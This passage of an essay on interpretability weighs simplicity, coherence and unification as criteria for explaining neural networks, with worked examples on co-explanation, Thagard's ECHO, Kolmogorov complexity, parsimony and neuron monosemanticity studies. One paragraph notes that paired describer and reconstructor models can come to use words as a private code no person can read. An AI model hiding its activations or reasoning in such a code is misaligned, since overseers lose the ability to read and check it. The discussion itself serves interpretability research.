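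Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head and finds that the network does worse on two tasks. Under explanation E, the same mechanism serves both tasks, but it may or may not involve this head. E therefore gives each result a probability of 0.5 and the two together a probability of 0.4. If the results were independent, the joint probability would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The co-explanation is log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.68 bits. Under E, seeing one result raises the probability of the other from 0.5 to 0.8.

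High co-explanation is not enough to make E the better explanation. Suppose that under a rival explanation the two results are independent and each has a probability of 0.9. The rival's co-explanation is zero, but it gives the actual pair of results a probability of 0.81, about twice as much as E does. Wojtowicz and DeDeo treat co-explanation as one part of the total log-probability. The other part, descriptiveness, is the sum of the results' separate log-probabilities. For E, co-explanation is 0.68 bits and descriptiveness is −2 bits, which add up to −1.32 bits, the base-2 log of 0.4.

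The split between the two parts depends on what counts as one observation. If the researcher records the two results as a single finding, E's co-explanation drops to zero, even though its prediction hasn't changed. Wojtowicz and DeDeo make the same point with an example in which doctors record the difference between temperature and blood oxygen instead of recording each separately.

They also note that co-explanation is lowest when an explanation leaves nothing uncertain. A circuit that determines the network's output for every input gives each output a probability of 1, so its co-explanation is log 1, or zero. This is awkward for interpretability, where researchers want circuits that predict the output exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate methods against a written rubric instead of computing the formula for real explanations. They rate circuits poorly on co-explanation because researchers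 usually study one circuit at a time and do not favour explanations that share parts across tasks. They give SAEs some credit because one dictionary must represent all the activations at a layer.

Unification is the co-explanation expected before seeing the data. Wojtowicz and DeDeo average over the results that E predicts. If E gives a probability of 0.4 to both results, 0.4 to neither and 0.1 to each alone, its unification is about 0.28 bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi average over the possible data instead. If the four outcomes are equally common, E's unification becomes −0.32 bits, because E predicts a connection between the results that doesn't exist. Wojtowicz and DeDeo's version measures how orderly the world would be if E were true, so a high score is not evidence that E is true.

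### Coherence with background knowledge

Bayesians measure fit with background knowledge by the prior, P(E | B), the probability of explanation E given the background theory B before the new data arrive. If two circuits predict the data equally well and one was three times as probable beforehand, it remains three times as probable afterwards. Nobody has a standard way to calculate this prior for a circuit. Wojtowicz and DeDeo also include simplicity in the prior, so it doesn't measure coherence alone.

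Researchers rely on indirect signs of coherence, such as whether an explanation reuses a component they already understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences and seem to contribute to many tasks. If an explanation of a new task includes induction heads, it needs fewer new mechanisms.

Another sign of coherence is agreement between methods, but it is evidence only if the methods could have disagreed, and it can influence people more than it should. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how people check automated labels, describes a feature that one participant could not identify from the examples. The participant tried "careful examination of records", a description on which several automated explanations agreed, then returned to the examples and found that some did not fit. Another participant read the agreed descriptions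 before the examples, which the study found anchored their interpretation.

### Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence

The philosopher Paul Thagard tried to combine these considerations in a single calculation. Thagard (1989), in *Explanatory coherence*, presented a theory with seven principles and a program, ECHO, that applies them. The test cases included Lavoisier's argument for oxygen against phlogiston and Darwin's argument for evolution against creationism. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives a revised list of principles:

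- Symmetry: if P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P.
- Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains and with any hypotheses that help it do so. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these connections are.
- Analogy: hypotheses cohere if they explain similar things in similar ways.
- Data priority: reports of observations are somewhat acceptable on their own.
- Contradiction: contradictory claims "incohere", meaning that they resist being held together.
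- Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same fact also incohere, unless one helps explain the other or they jointly explain something.
- Acceptability: how acceptable a claim is depends on its coherence with all the others. It falls if the claim leaves much of the relevant evidence unexplained.

ECHO turns each claim into a unit with an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). It links claims that cohere with a default weight of 0.04 and claims that incohere with a default weight of −0.06. A special evidence unit always has an activation of 1 and links to every observation. All other units start at 0.

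The program then updates the units again and again. A unit's net input is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of the link. If *a* is the unit's current activation, its next activation is

0.95*a* + net × (1 − *a*) if the net input is positive

0.95*a* + net × (*a* + 1) if it is zero or negative

The 0.95 makes activation fade unless something keeps it up. The updates continue until the numbers stop changing.

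The network that sorts questions from statements can serve as a test case, with punctuation and grammar as the rival explanations. Both explain the network's answers on the test set, so ECHO gives each a positive link to that observation and puts a negative link between them. If a researcher sets the joining unit to zero and the network then calls every question a statement, only the grammar explanation accounts for this, so it gets a positive link to that result as well.

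After one update, the two observations each have an activation of 0.04. After the next, grammar is at 0.0032 and punctuation at 0.0016, because two observations support grammar and only one supports punctuation. Grammar's activation keeps growing faster, and the negative link eventually pushes punctuation's below zero. Grammar settles at 0.51 and punctuation at −0.17, so ECHO ranks grammar higher.

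The result depends on what the researcher has entered:

| Observations besides the test-set answers | Punctuation | Grammar | Both needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joining unit set to zero | −0.17 | 0.51 | Not entered |
| Mark unit set to zero | 0.51 | −0.17 | Not entered |
| Both experiments | 0.32 | 0.32 | Not entered |
| Both experiments | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

In the first two rows, ECHO scores a wrong explanation clearly highest. With both experiments, it scores the two wrong explanations equally and accepts both to some degree. The right explanation, that the network needs punctuation and grammar together, scores highest only after someone thinks of it and enters it. ECHO also relies on the researcher to specify what explains what, and does not check these entries. The scores would change if the researcher entered the failed predictions as contradictions, which this simple version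 does not include.

Thagard tried a range of weights on the main examples and chose the defaults because they usually made the program settle quickly, not because of evidence about which theories turn out to be true. An activation of 0.52 is not a probability of 52%. Thagard presents ECHO as an easier alternative to a full probability calculation, which would require many conditional probabilities that nobody has. Philosophers have separately proved results about whether greater coherence makes a set of claims more likely to be true, and these are mostly discouraging.

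ECHO also builds in parsimony by giving weaker links to explanations that need more hypotheses. A researcher who enters "the network uses word order and question words" as two hypotheses instead of one makes the explanation less coherent just by splitting the sentence. If explanations that do well in ECHO are also simple, that is partly a result of how the program works, so it isn't independent support for either criterion.

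### Conflicts between the three kinds

Features can each be coherent without making sense together, and a score that checks one feature at a time cannot detect this. In one pair from *DECODE*, the first feature was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the second only on "state". Each feature's label was accurate. The problem became clear only when a participant compared the two and saw that the first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", which is an arbitrary way to divide up words.

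A label can also describe a feature's inputs accurately but omit its effect on the network's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying the feature made the network produce more words about war. Together, these findings suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label like "business competition" could get a high detection score without mentioning war.

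To measure how common this is, they tested labels in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the label to write sentences that should activate the feature and sentences that should not. In the output test, they amplified the feature and two others, and a language model had to pick which of the three resulting sets of text matched the label. Labels written from activating passages usually did better on the input test, while labels written from the words the feature promotes usually did better on the output test. The differences were often large, reaching 15% to 30%. Labels that combined both kinds of information did best overall. Which of two labels ranks higher can therefore depend on whether the test covers inputs or outputs.

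Readers are unlikely to notice what is missing from a label that describes a familiar topic, because it already sounds complete. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) includes a feature whose label led the researchers to expect more mentions of pigeons when they amplified it, but the model wrote "American Robin". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concerns systems in which one model describes activations in words and another rebuilds the activations from the description. It uses an older distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which here means how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. A description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" may convince a reader but be wrong. The two models can also come to use words as a private code that rebuilds the activations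 perfectly but that no person can read.

Scores based on inputs can also reject features that play a clear part in the computation. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the network produce words about reputation. No simple description fits the inputs that activate it. Its detection score is only 0.6, so a researcher who kept only features with high detection scores would discard it.

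## The view that simple and coherent explanations are more likely to be true

Many philosophers and scientists think that simple and coherent explanations are more likely to be true, whatever the subject. If they are right, interpretability researchers can rely on simplicity and coherence without first testing these criteria on neural networks. It would make sense, for example, to reject a feature because no simple description fits it.

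### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this view for interpretability. They define an explanatory virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth, and an explanatory value as a property that researchers prize, perhaps mistakenly. Their list of virtues combines Kuhn's criteria with ideas from Bayesian probability, the physicist David Deutsch, and the philosopher Carl Hempel, who held that scientific explanations appeal to general laws. They rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary highest.

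Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would stop it from accounting for what it is meant to explain. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter Persephone visits Hades. The myth predicts one winter a year, but a story about some other unhappy god would predict the same. The tilt of the earth's axis is much harder to replace, and it also implies that Australia has winter during the northern summer.

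Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Here Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data under E, and k(E) is a measure of complexity, such as length in bits. At a local maximum, no small edit to E raises the total. With base-2 logs, adding an exception that takes 5 bits to state raises the total only if it makes the data more than 32 times as probable. The total is the two-part description length with its sign reversed, so someone who scores explanations for both simplicity and being hard to vary counts their length twice.

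The formula doesn't quite capture Deutsch's idea. Replacing Demeter with a god whose name is equally long changes neither term, so the myth can still be at a local maximum unless the definition requires it to score strictly higher than every neighbour. The myth's real problem is that it falsely implies that winter comes everywhere at once. A local maximum is also compared only with similar explanations, so two very different accounts of the same behaviour can both be hard to vary, and this virtue then gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

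Ayonrinde and Jaburi use their list to rate interpretability methods:

- SAEs do fairly well on simplicity and on predicting new data. They are easy to vary, however, because some latents have almost no effect on the network's output and researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason.
- Circuits do well on accuracy and make testable claims. They do poorly on unification and on general laws, since there is often no principle that predicts which circuits a network will contain.
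- Compact proofs consider more of the virtues. A researcher turns an explanation into a program that proves a lower limit on the network's accuracy. Checking every input gives the exact accuracy but takes a great deal of computation, while a good explanation gives a limit nearly as high with much less. Nobody yet knows how to get useful limits for much larger models.

These ratings show which methods use the virtues, not which ones find true explanations. The scoring guide rates a method higher for using description length than for counting parts, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not compare how often each measure picks the right explanation. They refer readers to Samuel Schindler's book *Theoretical Virtues in Science* (2018) for the claim that the virtues indicate truth, so the framework depends on general arguments from the philosophy of science.

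### Simplicity as a basic principle

The philosopher Richard Swinburne makes the most direct argument. As quoted in *Is Simplicity Evidence of Truth?* (2007), he holds that if rival theories have equal scope, make the data equally probable and fit background knowledge equally well, the simplest is most probably true. The biologist Kent Holsinger, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that scientists rarely face rivals that explain the facts equally well. Ties in faithfulness are common in interpretability, so Swinburne's thesis could matter more there than in most sciences. However, its other conditions are harder to meet. Two circuits with the same faithfulness can differ in completeness, as the circuits for GPT-2 small did.

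Swinburne thinks it is obvious that the criteria scientists use, including simplicity, tend to lead them to the truth. He thinks nobody can establish the link between simplicity and truth by observation or derive it from anything more basic, so people have to accept it as a fundamental principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this will not persuade anyone who doesn't already find the link obvious. An interpretability researcher who doubts that the smallest faithful circuit is the right one gets no new reason from this argument to believe it.

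Others argue from the past success of simple theories. But a list of successes doesn't show that simple theories usually succeed, because most of them may have failed. Scientists may also have solved the problems with simple answers first, leaving those with more complex answers. In the early twentieth century, physicists thought that matter consisted only of protons and electrons, and they later had to add neutrons, neutrinos and two nuclear forces. The argument would also be circular if all generalising from experience relies on simplicity, because extending the past record to new cases is a generalisation of this kind.

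Some people deny that simplicity is generally a sign of truth. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, considered Ockham's razor useful in physics but dangerous in biology. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, sees no reason to think that simplicity always makes a scientific theory more plausible, and notes that it sometimes counts against one, as in sociology, where a very simple hypothesis is likely to be an oversimplification. I think it's fair to ask whether a trained network is more like the things studied in physics, biology or sociology, but the answer shouldn't matter if simplicity is a sign of truth in every field.

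### The Bayesian argument

Some Bayesians argue that simple hypotheses gain more support from the evidence, even without a prior preference for simplicity. A flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many possible results, so it assigns less to whichever one occurs.

Suppose a researcher ablates three attention heads one at a time and records whether each ablation breaks the behaviour, which gives eight possible patterns of results. Under a simple hypothesis, the heads form a single mechanism that the network either uses or doesn't, so either every ablation breaks the behaviour or none does. Under a flexible hypothesis, each head may or may not matter separately, so all eight patterns are possible. If the patterns are equally likely within each hypothesis, the probability that all three ablations break the behaviour is 1/2 under the simple hypothesis and 1/8 under the flexible one.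 Observing this result therefore favours the simple hypothesis by a factor of 4, which raises its probability to 80% if the two started out equally probable. The simple hypothesis gains this support because it ruled out the six mixed patterns, any of which would have refuted it.

The factor of 4 depends on how each hypothesis spreads its probability. If the researcher tested these heads because a search algorithm had picked them out as important, the flexible hypothesis might give a probability of 0.5 to the pattern in which all three matter, and the simple hypothesis would have no advantage. If that probability were 0.8, the evidence would favour the flexible hypothesis, even though it allows four times as many patterns.

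The philosopher Kevin Kelly raised another objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Each hypothesis is a collection of specific versions, two for the simple hypothesis and eight for the flexible one. After the experiment, only one version of each is left, and both of these predicted the result with certainty. Any difference between them must come from their priors:

| Version that predicted the result | Prior if the two hypotheses start equal | Prior if all ten versions start equal |
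| --- | --- | --- |
| A single mechanism, which the network uses | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| Separate heads, all of which matter | 1/16 | 1/10 |

If the hypotheses get equal priors, the first version's prior is four times as high as that of each version of the flexible hypothesis, and its entire advantage comes from this. The versions tie if each gets the same prior instead. A defender can reply that giving versions equal priors gives the flexible hypothesis a prior of 80% just for having more of them, which also needs a justification. Probability theory doesn't settle which starting point is right.

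The argument also applies only when fixing some of the complex hypothesis's settings produces the simple one, so it doesn't cover a choice between two circuits that share no units.

### How the choice of language affects simplicity

Another problem with preferring short explanations is that their length depends on the language used to state them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's best-known example uses the invented word "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. "Bleen" swaps the colours. If the date is in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are grue" sounds contrived in English because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", as grue if first examined before it and bleen otherwise.

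The same reversal can happen in a network. Suppose two neurons have activations *p* and *q*, and *q* is 0 on every input in the test set. One explanation is that the next layer reads *p*, and another is that it reads *p* + *q*. Both fit the data perfectly. In one code, the basic quantities are *p* and *q*. In another, they are *q* and a latent *s*, which equals *p* + *q*. If naming a quantity takes 4 bits and a plus or minus sign takes 6, the lengths are:

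| Explanation | Code that names *p* and *q* | Code that names *s* and *q* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The next layer reads *p* | *p*: 4 bits | *s* − *q*: 14 bits |
| The next layer reads *p* + *q* | *p* + *q*: 14 bits | *s*: 4 bits |

A common prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of length. The first explanation is then 1,024 times as probable as the second under the first code, and the ratio is reversed under the other code.

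Counting the definition of *s* toward the length of the second code assumes that neurons are the natural starting point. Someone who started with *s* and *q* would count the definition of *p* instead, and many interpretability researchers think that single neurons are the wrong units.

An early proposal by the statistician Harold Jeffreys has a similar weakness. Jeffreys gave a law a prior of 2⁻ᵏ, where *k* includes the sizes of the numbers in its equation. Rewriting a speed of 2 metres per second as 200 centimetres per second adds 198 to *k*, although the law is the same.

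The usual reply comes from information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This length depends on the programming language, but a program in one language can run in another if it comes with a translator. Switching languages therefore changes the shortest length by at most a constant, whatever is being described, and that constant makes little difference when the descriptions are very long.

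The choice of language can change which of two explanations is simpler. Suppose *c* is 50 bits and the explanations take 100 and 130 bits in one language. In another, they could take 150 and 80. The order is certain to stay the same only if the gap is more than twice *c*, and a translator between real programming languages can take thousands of bits. Also, no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. More data can outweigh a fixed bias from the language, as a few inputs with a non-zero *q* could in the earlier example, but then the researcher can choose the explanation using the data and no longer needs simplicity to break the tie.

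### Unification as evidence

Coherence is more plausibly evidence of truth when it takes the form of unification. Myrvold argues in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* that a theory unifies phenomena if it makes them informative about one another. For example, Mars takes about 687 days to circle the sun, and about every 780 days it appears to move backwards across the sky. These periods are independent in Ptolemy's system, but in Copernicus's system Mars appears to reverse when the earth overtakes it, so the lengths of the two planets' years determine the 780 days.

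Myrvold shows that this contributes to the support a theory receives, without assuming that nature is simple. If support is the log of how many times more probable a theory makes the evidence, the support from two results is

support from e₁ + support from e₂ + (*I*ₕ − *I*)

where *I*ₕ measures how strongly the results are connected if the theory is true, and *I* measures their connection before anyone assumes the theory. The first of these is the co-explanation score from earlier. In the example there, ablating a head harmed two tasks. This favours the unifying explanation over a rival that treats the two results as independent coin flips by a factor of 0.4 ÷ 0.25, or 1.6.

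If only one particular task had suffered, that result would have had a probability of 0.1 under the unifying explanation and 0.25 under its rival, so the predicted connection would have counted against the unifying explanation by a factor of 2.5. Unification therefore helps only when the predicted connection exists, and the probability of the data under the explanation already reflects that help. A researcher who calculates this probability and then adds a bonus for coherence counts the same evidence twice.

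A later paper, *On the Evidential Import of Unification* (2022), distinguishes this kind of unification from tracing several phenomena to a common origin. It argues that, for someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' theorem, only this kind of unification adds support to a theory, and that a common origin is at best a limited rule of thumb. In *Unification and Surprise*, Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid object that this view of evidence is too narrow and should include observations outside the theory's intended subject. In *Discussion*, Forster accepts that Myrvold has identified something important about unified theories, but thinks predictive accuracy explains its value better than Bayesian support does.

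### Does coherence make a set of claims more probable?

Unification concerns how an explanation connects the data, while coherence concerns how well the parts of the explanation fit one another. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true. Their result holds even under favourable conditions, where each claim has its own source of evidence, the sources are independent and equally reliable, and each source is more likely to report a claim if it is true. The sets being compared also have the same prior probability of being entirely true.

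The following invented case shows why. Two explanations each consist of three claims about attention heads, and a separate experiment supports each claim. Before the experiments, these are the chances that a given number of the claims are false:

| False claims | Explanation A | Explanation B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 30% | 10% |
| Two | 0% | 80% |
| Three | 60% | 0% |

Suppose a positive result is ten times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false. After three positive results, A has a 77% chance of being entirely true and B has an 85% chance. If a positive result is only twice as likely when the claim is true, the chances are 31% for A and 29% for B. A measure of coherence depends only on how the claims relate to one another, so it ranks the two explanations the same way in both cases and, whichever it ranks higher, is wrong in one of them. This reversal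 cannot happen with only two claims.

Erik Olsson reached a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005) under different conditions. The sources are still independent, and each report raises the probability of the claim on its own, but nobody knows whether the sources are reliable, so their agreement is also evidence about their reliability. Olsson does not require the claims to have the same prior probability. Even with the chance of reliability held fixed, no measure of coherence that distinguishes between such cases always gives the more probable claim a higher score.

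Suppose two methods identify the same attention head as responsible for a behaviour, and each method either always finds the right head or picks one at random. If each has a 50% chance of being reliable, the head they agree on is 93% likely to be right when there are ten candidates and 90% likely when there are two, because the methods are less likely to agree by luck when there are ten. But if each has only a 10% chance of being reliable, the figures are 33% and 60%, because the low prior for any one of ten heads now matters more. How strongly agreement supports the conclusion therefore depends on how reliable the methods are, which can't be determined from the agreement alone.

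These theorems show that greater coherence doesn't guarantee a higher probability of truth, but coherence could still be a useful guide. Bovens and Hartmann themselves suggest ranking one set of claims as more coherent than another only when it scores higher at every level of source reliability. Franz Dietrich and Luca Moretti, in *On Coherent Sets and the Transmission of Confirmation* (2005), proved that if claims are coherent enough by certain measures, evidence for one also supports the others. This result would help a researcher who can test only part of a circuit.

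Other philosophers have tested coherence measures by simulation. Staffan Angere, in *The Defeasible Nature of Coherentist Justification* (2007), found that several measures are useful but fallible indicators of which claims are probable. David Glass, in *Inference to the Best Explanation: Does It Track Truth?* (2012), found that choosing the explanation with the highest overlap measure identified the true one almost as often as choosing the most probable one. The overlap measure is the probability that the hypothesis and the evidence are both true, divided by the probability that at least one is.

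This is a good result for the overlap measure, but calculating the measure requires the prior probability of the hypothesis. A simulation can supply the correct prior because the program uses it to pick the true hypothesis. Nobody has the correct prior for a hypothesis about circuits in a language model, so the simulations don't show that coherence would work as well for those hypotheses.

### Where a prior and a language could come from

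The general arguments do support the claim that the shorter of two equally accurate explanations is more likely to be true, if a researcher has good reason to use a particular code and to halve an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit in that code. An explanation that is 10 bits shorter would then be about a thousand times as likely. The arguments also support treating coherence as evidence if the researcher knows how probable the claims are together and how reliable the experiments are.

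In their companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. The right code might then be the language that the network itself uses. If the network computes with *s*, for example, *s* would be a better basic quantity than *p*. But researchers look for those quantities with tools such as SAEs, whose training already penalises active latents. A preference for simplicity would then have helped to choose the language in which they measure simplicity.

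## The view that simplicity is warranted only by facts about networks

The philosophers Elliott Sober and John Norton think that every sound appeal to simplicity rests on facts about the particular field, not on a general link between simplicity and truth. In *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, Norton argues that such appeals are shorthand for these background facts, and quotes an earlier statement by Sober: "Appeal to simplicity is a surrogate for stating an empirical background theory." If Sober and Norton are right, researchers should prefer the smaller of two faithful circuits only when they know something about networks that makes the smaller one more likely to be correct.

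Norton uses the example of bird tracks on a beach to argue that background knowledge, rather than simplicity, explains what people infer. From a single line of tracks, people infer one bird rather than two one-legged birds hopping in step, because they know that one-legged birds are rare. One bird is also the simpler hypothesis in this case. But when tracks cover the whole beach, people infer a flock because they know that flocks are common, even though the simplest hypothesis is that one bird made all the tracks.

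### Parsimony in evolutionary trees

Sober's main case comes from biology. Some biologists work out which species are most closely related by using maximum parsimony, which picks the family tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. Sober (2022), in *Philosophy in Science*, recalls a long dispute between biologists who defended this method on general grounds and others who wanted to calculate how probable each tree makes the data.

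An invented example shows what was at stake. Species B and C are each other's closest relatives, and A is more distant. The common ancestor of all three had none of the traits under study, and a trait can appear but never disappear. If only two species share a trait, a tree that makes them closest relatives needs one change to explain it, and any other tree needs two. Parsimony therefore picks the pair with the most traits of this kind. These are the expected numbers out of 10,000 traits:

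| Chance that a trait appears on a branch of the tree | B and C only | A and B only | A and C only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% on every branch | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 40% on the branches leading only to A or only to B, 1% on the others | 84 | 1,568 | 24 |

In the first row, parsimony finds the right tree. In the second, A and B have independently evolved the same traits so often that parsimony wrongly pairs them, and collecting more traits makes this error more certain. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein pointed out this problem in 1978.

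Felsenstein had also shown that if changes are very rare, the most parsimonious tree is the one that makes the data most probable. Many biologists concluded that parsimony assumes rare changes. Sober replies that this doesn't follow, because Tuffley and Steel later derived the same result from a model in which changes can be common. Rare changes are enough to justify parsimony, but other facts could justify it too. Similarly, if one proposed fact about networks turns out to be false, a different one might still justify preferring small circuits.

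A justification from one field may not carry over to another. In curve fitting, people prefer simple curves because they assume that the data consist of a true curve plus random error, and a flexible curve will fit the error. *Simplicity in Model Selection*, also by Norton, shows that a standard statistical penalty for extra parameters follows from assumptions about how the data arose, not from an assumption that nature is simple. But a network's activations contain no measurement error. Norton discusses a similar case, in which someone fits an approximate formula to the exact proportion of prime numbers up to 100, so the error is in the curve and not in the data. Likewise, when a circuit only roughly reproduces a network's output, the error is in the circuit. The circuit could still fit accidents in the choice of test sentences, but a researcher can check by running the network on more sentences.

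### What a fact about networks would have to show

A fact about networks justifies parsimony only if it makes the explanation with fewer parts or bits more likely to describe the real mechanism. Researchers must also be able to establish that fact without relying on parsimony. The main objection to this view is that they often can't, because much of the evidence that networks are simple inside comes from explanations that researchers chose for their simplicity.

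*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that language models don't fit extra features into their neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. One of its four reasons is that the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer subcomponents in use than there are neurons. But the method penalizes each subcomponent the model needs, so the low count is partly a result of that penalty. The count is still some evidence, because the subcomponents also had to reproduce the model's output, which limits how far the penalty can reduce their number.

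### What training tends to find

Simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions, is a more promising candidate. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network learns whichever rule minimises

*L* + *N* × *c*

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of training examples, and *c* is the average number of bits per example needed to state the right answers given the rule's predictions. Suppose a rule based on colour has an *L* of 100 and a *c* of 0.5, while a rule based on shape has an *L* of 1,000 and a *c* of 0.3. The colour rule has the lower total for up to 4,500 examples, and the shape rule has the lower total after that.

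Marty and colleagues tested this on networks that classified images of handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour and a small watermark also gave clues to the answer. To estimate *L* for each feature, they trained networks on data in which only that feature was informative and added up the extra errors the networks made while learning. In this sense, a simple rule is one that a network can learn from few examples.

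They then trained new networks on different amounts of data and shuffled one feature at a time in the test images to see which the networks relied on. In one version of the task, networks trained on little data used colour and those trained on more used shape. In another, the watermarks were the best clue, but a network had to memorise many arbitrary patterns to use them. Networks relied on shape until they had enough data to switch to the watermarks. Across all versions, the predicted and actual switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicted a sudden change.

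The objection doesn't apply to this evidence, because shuffling a feature shows whether a network relies on it, however simple the feature is, and nobody had to choose an explanation first. However, the theory gives less support to parsimony as the amount of data grows. A rule that takes a million extra bits to describe but saves a thousandth of a bit per example is worth learning after a billion examples. Language models train on far more text than that, so the theory predicts that they will learn complex features wherever those features improve predictions even slightly. The experiment also used features that were easy to separate, and Marty and colleagues warn that on real tasks a network may blend several partly useful features.

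A rule that is easy to learn does not necessarily have a circuit with few parts. In the invented network that sorts questions from statements, simplicity bias would favour the punctuation explanation if question marks were easier to learn than grammar and the training set was small. This would be because of how networks learn, not because the punctuation circuit has one unit and the grammar circuit has three. A network can also compute a simple function redundantly, and redundancy does occur in practice, as in GPT-2 small's backup heads.

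### Compositional sparsity and modularity

A function is compositionally sparse if it breaks down into a manageable number of smaller functions, each of which depends on only a few variables. For example, a table showing whether an odd number of 64 switches are on would need about 18 quintillion rows, but 63 steps, each combining two values with a four-row table, give the same answer. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse and that deep networks of manageable size can approximate such functions. They argue from this that breaking a network into simple parts won't produce an unmanageably large wiring diagram.

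This is a theorem, so it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of explanation, and the objection doesn't apply to it either. But it is too weak to justify preferring one circuit to another. A trained network is itself an efficient calculation, and listing all its additions, multiplications and nonlinear steps already breaks it into functions of one or two variables. For a large model, that list would have billions of entries and explain almost nothing. The theorem also doesn't determine which breakdown the network uses, so the punctuation and grammar circuits both satisfy it.

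Modularity would help more. A network is modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs, so an explanation of one behaviour could leave out most of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues assume modularity when they decompose a network's weights, because they think nobody could separate a network into working parts if it used all of its mechanisms equally on every input. They give some support for this assumption. For example, a neuron that is inactive on a given input has no effect on later layers, so the network doesn't use the weights that depend on that neuron for that input.

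This shows that networks use different weights on different inputs, but not that the weights form a small number of mechanisms. The objection applies to the components that Bushnaq and colleagues find, because of the penalties used in training. Their ablation tests provide evidence that is more independent, because a penalty can't make a part unnecessary if the network needs it. They acknowledge in a footnote that treating the components as a network's true mechanisms requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

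### Whether neurons have one job

If most neurons have a single job, circuits have natural parts to count, and an explanation that gives a neuron one role is more plausible from the start than one that gives it three. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons do have a single job, contrary to the belief that led many researchers to SAEs. It counts jobs per "pole", meaning one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one job when positive and another when negative has two single-job poles. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% do something nobody yet understands.

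These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who watched it develop might count one job that grew, while someone who saw only the result might count two. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs. The neuron has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species.

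The choice of language matters here, as it did for "grue". *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) compares two small networks that classify points by their coordinates, *x* and *y*. Each first-layer neuron responds to a single coordinate in one network and to a mixture of both in the other. Turning the axes by 45 degrees swaps the two descriptions. Cammarata accepts that the exact percentage depends on such choices, but thinks it is more important to know why things share a neuron.

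In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, it seems to have two unrelated jobs, though it adds the same thing to the output in both cases. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so a large circuit can consist of simple parts.

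The objection applies only partly to the neuron findings. Ordinary training doesn't penalise active neurons as SAE training penalises active latents, yet Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. But deciding that a neuron's examples all belong to one job is a judgement of coherence, and a researcher who expects a single job may look harder for a description that covers every example. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) avoids this problem by training networks on data with known clusters, so nobody had to decide afterwards what a neuron's examples had in common. A substantial fraction of the neurons that had specialised in one cluster were active mainly on that cluster. It is less clear how far this result extends to language, which doesn't come with labelled clusters.

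Another way to avoid judging descriptions is to remove neurons and measure how much worse the model predicts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

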